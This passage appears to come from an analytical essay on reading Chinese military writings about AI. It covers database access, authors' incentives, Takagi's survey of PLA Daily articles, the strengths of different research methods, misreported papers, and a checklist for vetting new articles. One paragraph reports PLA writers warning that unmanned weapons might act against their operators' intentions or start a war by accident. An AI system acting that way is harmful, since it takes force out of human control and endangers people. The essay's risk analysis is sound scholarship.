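It is hard to tell why PLA authors leave a subject out. An officer who never writes that party control slows decisions may disagree, may not have thought of it, or may know that no editor would print it. PLA authors describe Maven in detail and say little about any Chinese equivalent, but that may be because only the American system is safe to describe.

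### What foreigners can still read

Foreign access to Chinese journals has shrunk, though by less than some accounts suggest. CNKI, the main academic database, holds more than 90 per cent of the scholarly work published in China, according to an estimate in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). In April 2023, CNKI cut foreign universities off from some of its resources. The Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think tanks had helped prompt the restrictions. CSET, one of the think tanks the Journal named, said its access had changed that March.

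The University of California had regained access to CNKI's dissertations, census data and statistical yearbooks by April 2024, according to the California Digital Library's notice *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). The suspension had not covered academic journals, although CNKI separately removed some articles to check their copyright. Researchers can also connect through a Chinese internet address or buy restricted files from sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, as The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) explains.

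The military's own publications are a bigger problem. Morris (2026) writes in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that the journal China Military Science appears to be no longer available to the public, and that the PLA withdrew its air force and navy newspapers several years ago. Some people outside the PLA evidently still get the journal, since Bloomberg reported on two articles from its August 2026 issue, but scholars may be unable to check quotations from it.

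The textbooks that foreign specialists rely on are also old. The most authoritative public edition of *Science of Military Strategy* dates from 2013, and *Science of Campaigns*, which explains how the PLA would conduct operations, dates from 2006. PLA contacts suggested to Morris that no new edition of the strategy textbook was coming. The CMC issued trial guidelines on joint operations in November 2020 but has not released the full text. If the PLA has decided how to fight with AI, the decision is probably recorded in documents like these. PLA Daily is much easier to get, so foreigners may give it more weight than it deserves.

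### Reasons to exaggerate

Scholars at PLA universities need publications and grants, like scholars elsewhere. In The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* (2019), Joel Wuthnow warns that it can be hard to tell well-informed Chinese experts from merely prolific ones. He also describes the army, navy and air force competing for money by stressing missions that need expensive equipment. An article on how badly a service needs AI may be part of that competition.

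Praise for American technology can serve the same purpose. In 2017 Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote that the United States was trying to widen its lead through AI and that China "urgently needs to catch up". *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found that the group was one of the three state companies that won the most contracts in a sample of the PLA's AI purchases from 2023 and 2024. Wang may have been sincere, but the company stood to gain if the PLA agreed.

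Other texts are meant to teach or rally their readers. Zhang (2024) wrote *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* for a series in the navy's newspaper that was meant to help sailors understand intelligent warfare and Xi's instructions about it. The article shows what the navy wanted sailors to learn, but not whether they learned it.

Calls for urgency are also not new in this literature. In 1988, Qian Xiaojiang pointed to rapid American progress in decision-support software and argued that China should "have some sense of urgency". Such appeals have appeared for nearly four decades, so a new one is weak evidence that Chinese officers have become more alarmed.

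### Takagi's 370 articles

Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, examined all the articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, about 370 of them. Of these, 132 discussed intelligentization or the military use of AI. He counted the articles that supported four main uses:

- helping commanders make decisions (40 articles);
- unmanned weapons (27);
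- "cognitive domain operations", or cognitive warfare (14);
- awareness of what is happening on the battlefield (10).

The counts for the four groups add up to 91, so at least 41 of the 132 articles belong to none of them. Takagi also found articles on training, logistics and weapons development.

Some authors expected AI to take over command in three phases. In the first, it would improve human decisions, for example by finding past battles that resemble the present one. In the second, it would turn a commander's guidance into plans for reconnaissance, firing and eventually a whole operation. In the third, it would dominate decisions from planning through combat.

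The writers also admit many risks. Unmanned weapons might act against their operators' intentions or start a war by accident, and fighting might move too fast for political leaders to control. Reconnaissance produces masses of data that nobody has labelled, and the enemy will have falsified some of it. Several writers were dismissive of ChatGPT, saying that it only predicts the next word, can't be updated in real time, and gives random answers on military subjects that its training data didn't cover.

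Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware of the dangers and limitations of AI" and knows that its reforms might rest on an overestimate, although the title of his article suggests that it expects too much of AI. He says the PLA is continuing anyway because its writers think AI will create new forms of war. One argument in their articles is that a large enough model can suddenly acquire new abilities, as ChatGPT seemed to. Another is that today's military problems might vanish, just as the manure problem caused by London's 300,000 horses did when cars arrived. The comparison with cars is a poor argument for trusting a new technology, since cars brought problems of their own.

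Takagi answers with two historical cases. In the 1920s the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet argued that bombing alone could break an enemy's will, but no country in the Second World War surrendered solely because of bombing. By contrast, Germany beat France in 1940 using a theory of tank warfare it had begun developing while tanks were still immature.

Takagi attributes both the warnings and the hopes to "the PLA", but they may come from different authors, and he doesn't count how many articles contain each. A newspaper can print both even if no one in the high command holds both views.

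### Did they expect too much?

The sceptics of 2023 expected too little of the software. AI models now look up current information and carry out long tasks by themselves. It is still fair to say that a language model produces text by predicting the next word, but that description turned out to be a bad guide to what the model could do.

The warnings about data have proved more accurate. The outdated American record of the school in Minab is the kind of error these authors warned about, whatever part the software played in the strike.

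The Iran war gives less support to the grander predictions. Maven ranked targets and proposed strikes, which resembles parts of the second phase, but officers chose among the proposals. No public evidence shows that any armed force has reached the third phase. The campaign looked like a much faster air war, hardly a new form of war that defied common sense. Hitting targets at that speed didn't end the fighting, and Douhet's followers were also wrong to assume that destroying enough targets would end a war.

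So far, many PLA authors seem to have underestimated the models, and some seem to have overestimated how much good models help to win a war. But the United States was using its own systems against weak air defences, so the war can't show how well the PLA would use AI. It also didn't test ideas such as swarms of underwater drones attacking ships from the deep sea. PLA Daily's short account of Maven's role in the Venezuela raid adds little.

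CSET found that Chinese experts overestimated American military AI. Takagi addresses a different question, which is what the technology will eventually do. An officer who misjudges how much the Americans have can still be right about that.

### What each method misses

Close reading is the best way to follow an argument. Dahm noticed that the Chinese text of the 2019 white paper differs from the official English, which he couldn't have found by counting English keywords. He also found real disagreement, and writes that the Chinese military "is not a hive mind". But he names only nine articles when describing the debate, and a reader who picks nine articles can't tell from them whether they are typical.

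Researchers try to solve that problem by coding a sample of articles, asking the same questions about each one. CSET and Bresnick did this, and the RAND team did it less formally. The results depend heavily on which journals the researchers search. People who doubt that AI matters also tend not to write about it. Li Hao and Du Yanbo are an exception. They warned in 2022 that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA.

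*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (International Affairs, 2025) quotes Li and Du as a rare dissent among 140 Chinese articles. The study used software to count the words in every CNKI article from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and it was mentioned more often than all other countries combined. This is good evidence that Chinese authors use the United States as their yardstick. But a title search misses an article called, say, "Drones in naval combat", and a word count doesn't show whether an author admires or fears the United States. Lim's much larger count of PLA Daily articles has the same weakness.

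Procurement records are stronger evidence than published writings, because the PLA needs suppliers to understand what it wants, but they still give a narrow view. McFaul and colleagues found values for 2,090 of their 2,857 contracts, totalling $535.5 million. The average was about $256,000, enough for software or a prototype but not a major weapons programme. The researchers had no classified documents and were missing a set of contracts from early 2023.

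Probasco and colleagues, who studied more than 9,000 requests for bids, likewise can't say whether the PLA adopted what it asked for. They used a language model to help pick out and translate the documents, then reviewed a large subset by hand. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers don't cite individual ones because the material is sensitive. Other scholars therefore have to ask the researchers for the evidence, which makes the findings harder to check than a count of newspaper articles.

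Close reading, coded samples and keyword counts all find that Chinese authors focus mainly on the United States and mostly think it is ahead. Decision support is the largest of Takagi's four groups and a major theme of the procurement requests, so it is prominent in both official theory and actual spending. This is the most useful agreement between the methods, because the newspaper's authors and the purchasing offices write for different readers. Agreement among the journal studies is less useful, since they draw on many of the same institutions. None of the methods can show how well a Chinese system would work in a war.

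### How a technical paper became a threat

The US Air Force's intelligence centre, NASIC, used a quotation to suggest that China would threaten satellites in orbit, crediting it to "Liying Zhan" of an army missile academy. The quotation seemed "too good to be true" to a writer at the American blog Arms Control Wonk (2005), who looked for the original with a colleague.

They found a three-page article in a Chinese missile journal, a brief analysis of anti-satellite weapons and defenses against them. NASIC had misspelled the surname of the article's first author, Zhang Liying, and left out her two co-authors. The blog's main complaint was the translation, which it called a "distorted hack job".

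The translation was distorted, but even a perfect one would have shown only what three specialists wrote in a technical journal. NASIC used it as evidence of what China would do. The claim looked more official with each source that repeated it, until it carried the authority of an American intelligence agency.

Citing a single Chinese journal paper, the South China Morning Post reported that PLA researchers had tested a "military AI" on Ernie, a language model from the Chinese company Baidu. According to Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, the paper was vague, badly written and only theoretical, and described no such military AI. As the title indicates, the story cut Baidu's market value by 36 billion Hong Kong dollars.

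### Each side quotes the other

Chinese and American authors each cite the other country's documents to argue that their own country should work faster on AI. Dahm found PLA writers quoting the Pentagon's AI strategy, the findings of an American commission on AI, and calls for the United States to form alliances against Chinese AI. PLA writers thus used American warnings about China as evidence that the United States was a threat.

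The American side of the exchange is just as easy to document. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), which was testimony to a congressional commission, drew on Chinese writings. That November the commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a translation of a PLA Daily essay from January 2025, opens with that recommendation and notes how often Americans cite China as a reason to race.

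Probasco and colleagues argue that Washington should reform its own purchasing because the PLA buys quickly. In April 2026, as a House committee prepared to discuss limits on chip exports, McFaul and Bresnick used the same kind of records to argue for such limits in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In its earlier study, CSET had advised Washington to avoid an arms race, partly because Chinese experts so often use the American lead to justify more spending.

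This shows that people on both sides use the other's words in argument, but the evidence that those words changed what either government did is thinner. Both had plenty of other reasons to want military AI. Kania, in the Hoover Institution paper, writes that perceptions of each other's progress were a key influence on both countries' efforts. China published its national AI plan in July 2017, the year after two White House reports on AI, and some analysts saw close similarities. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* argues that talk of China winning the race encouraged American chip controls, and warns that such fears could be self-fulfilling.

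Restrictions on information could make this worse. If the Wall Street Journal was right, American studies of Chinese sources helped persuade Beijing to close some of them. Morris expects American officials to assume the worst about China when they have fewer sources. In American war games, he has already seen players representing China choose early nuclear strikes, which he thinks contradicts Chinese doctrine and China's past behaviour.

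### Tests for a new article

When a Chinese article on American AI makes news abroad, a reader can check most of the following in an hour:

1. Find the Chinese original and read the sentences around the quotation. If nobody can produce the original, treat the claim as a rumour.
2. Look up what else the author has written. Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defense University, was writing about AlphaGo in 2016, and apparently the same man co-wrote the AGI essay in 2025. Someone with such a long record is more likely to know the subject than a newcomer, though still doesn't speak for the CMC.
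3. Ask who is supposed to read it, and what the author or the author's employer would gain if they agreed.
4. Trace what it says about American systems. If the source is an American press report or a company's advertising, the article adds no independent evidence about those systems.
5. Discount the urgency and look for whatever is unusual, such as a named Chinese unit, a failed exercise or an argument against buying more AI.
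6. Check whether the article describes something the PLA has, something it has tried or something the author would like. Then look for a contract, a photograph or an exercise that supports it.
7. Search the same newspaper or journal for an article that argues the opposite. PLA Daily's conflicting articles about attacks on command posts show why this is worth doing.
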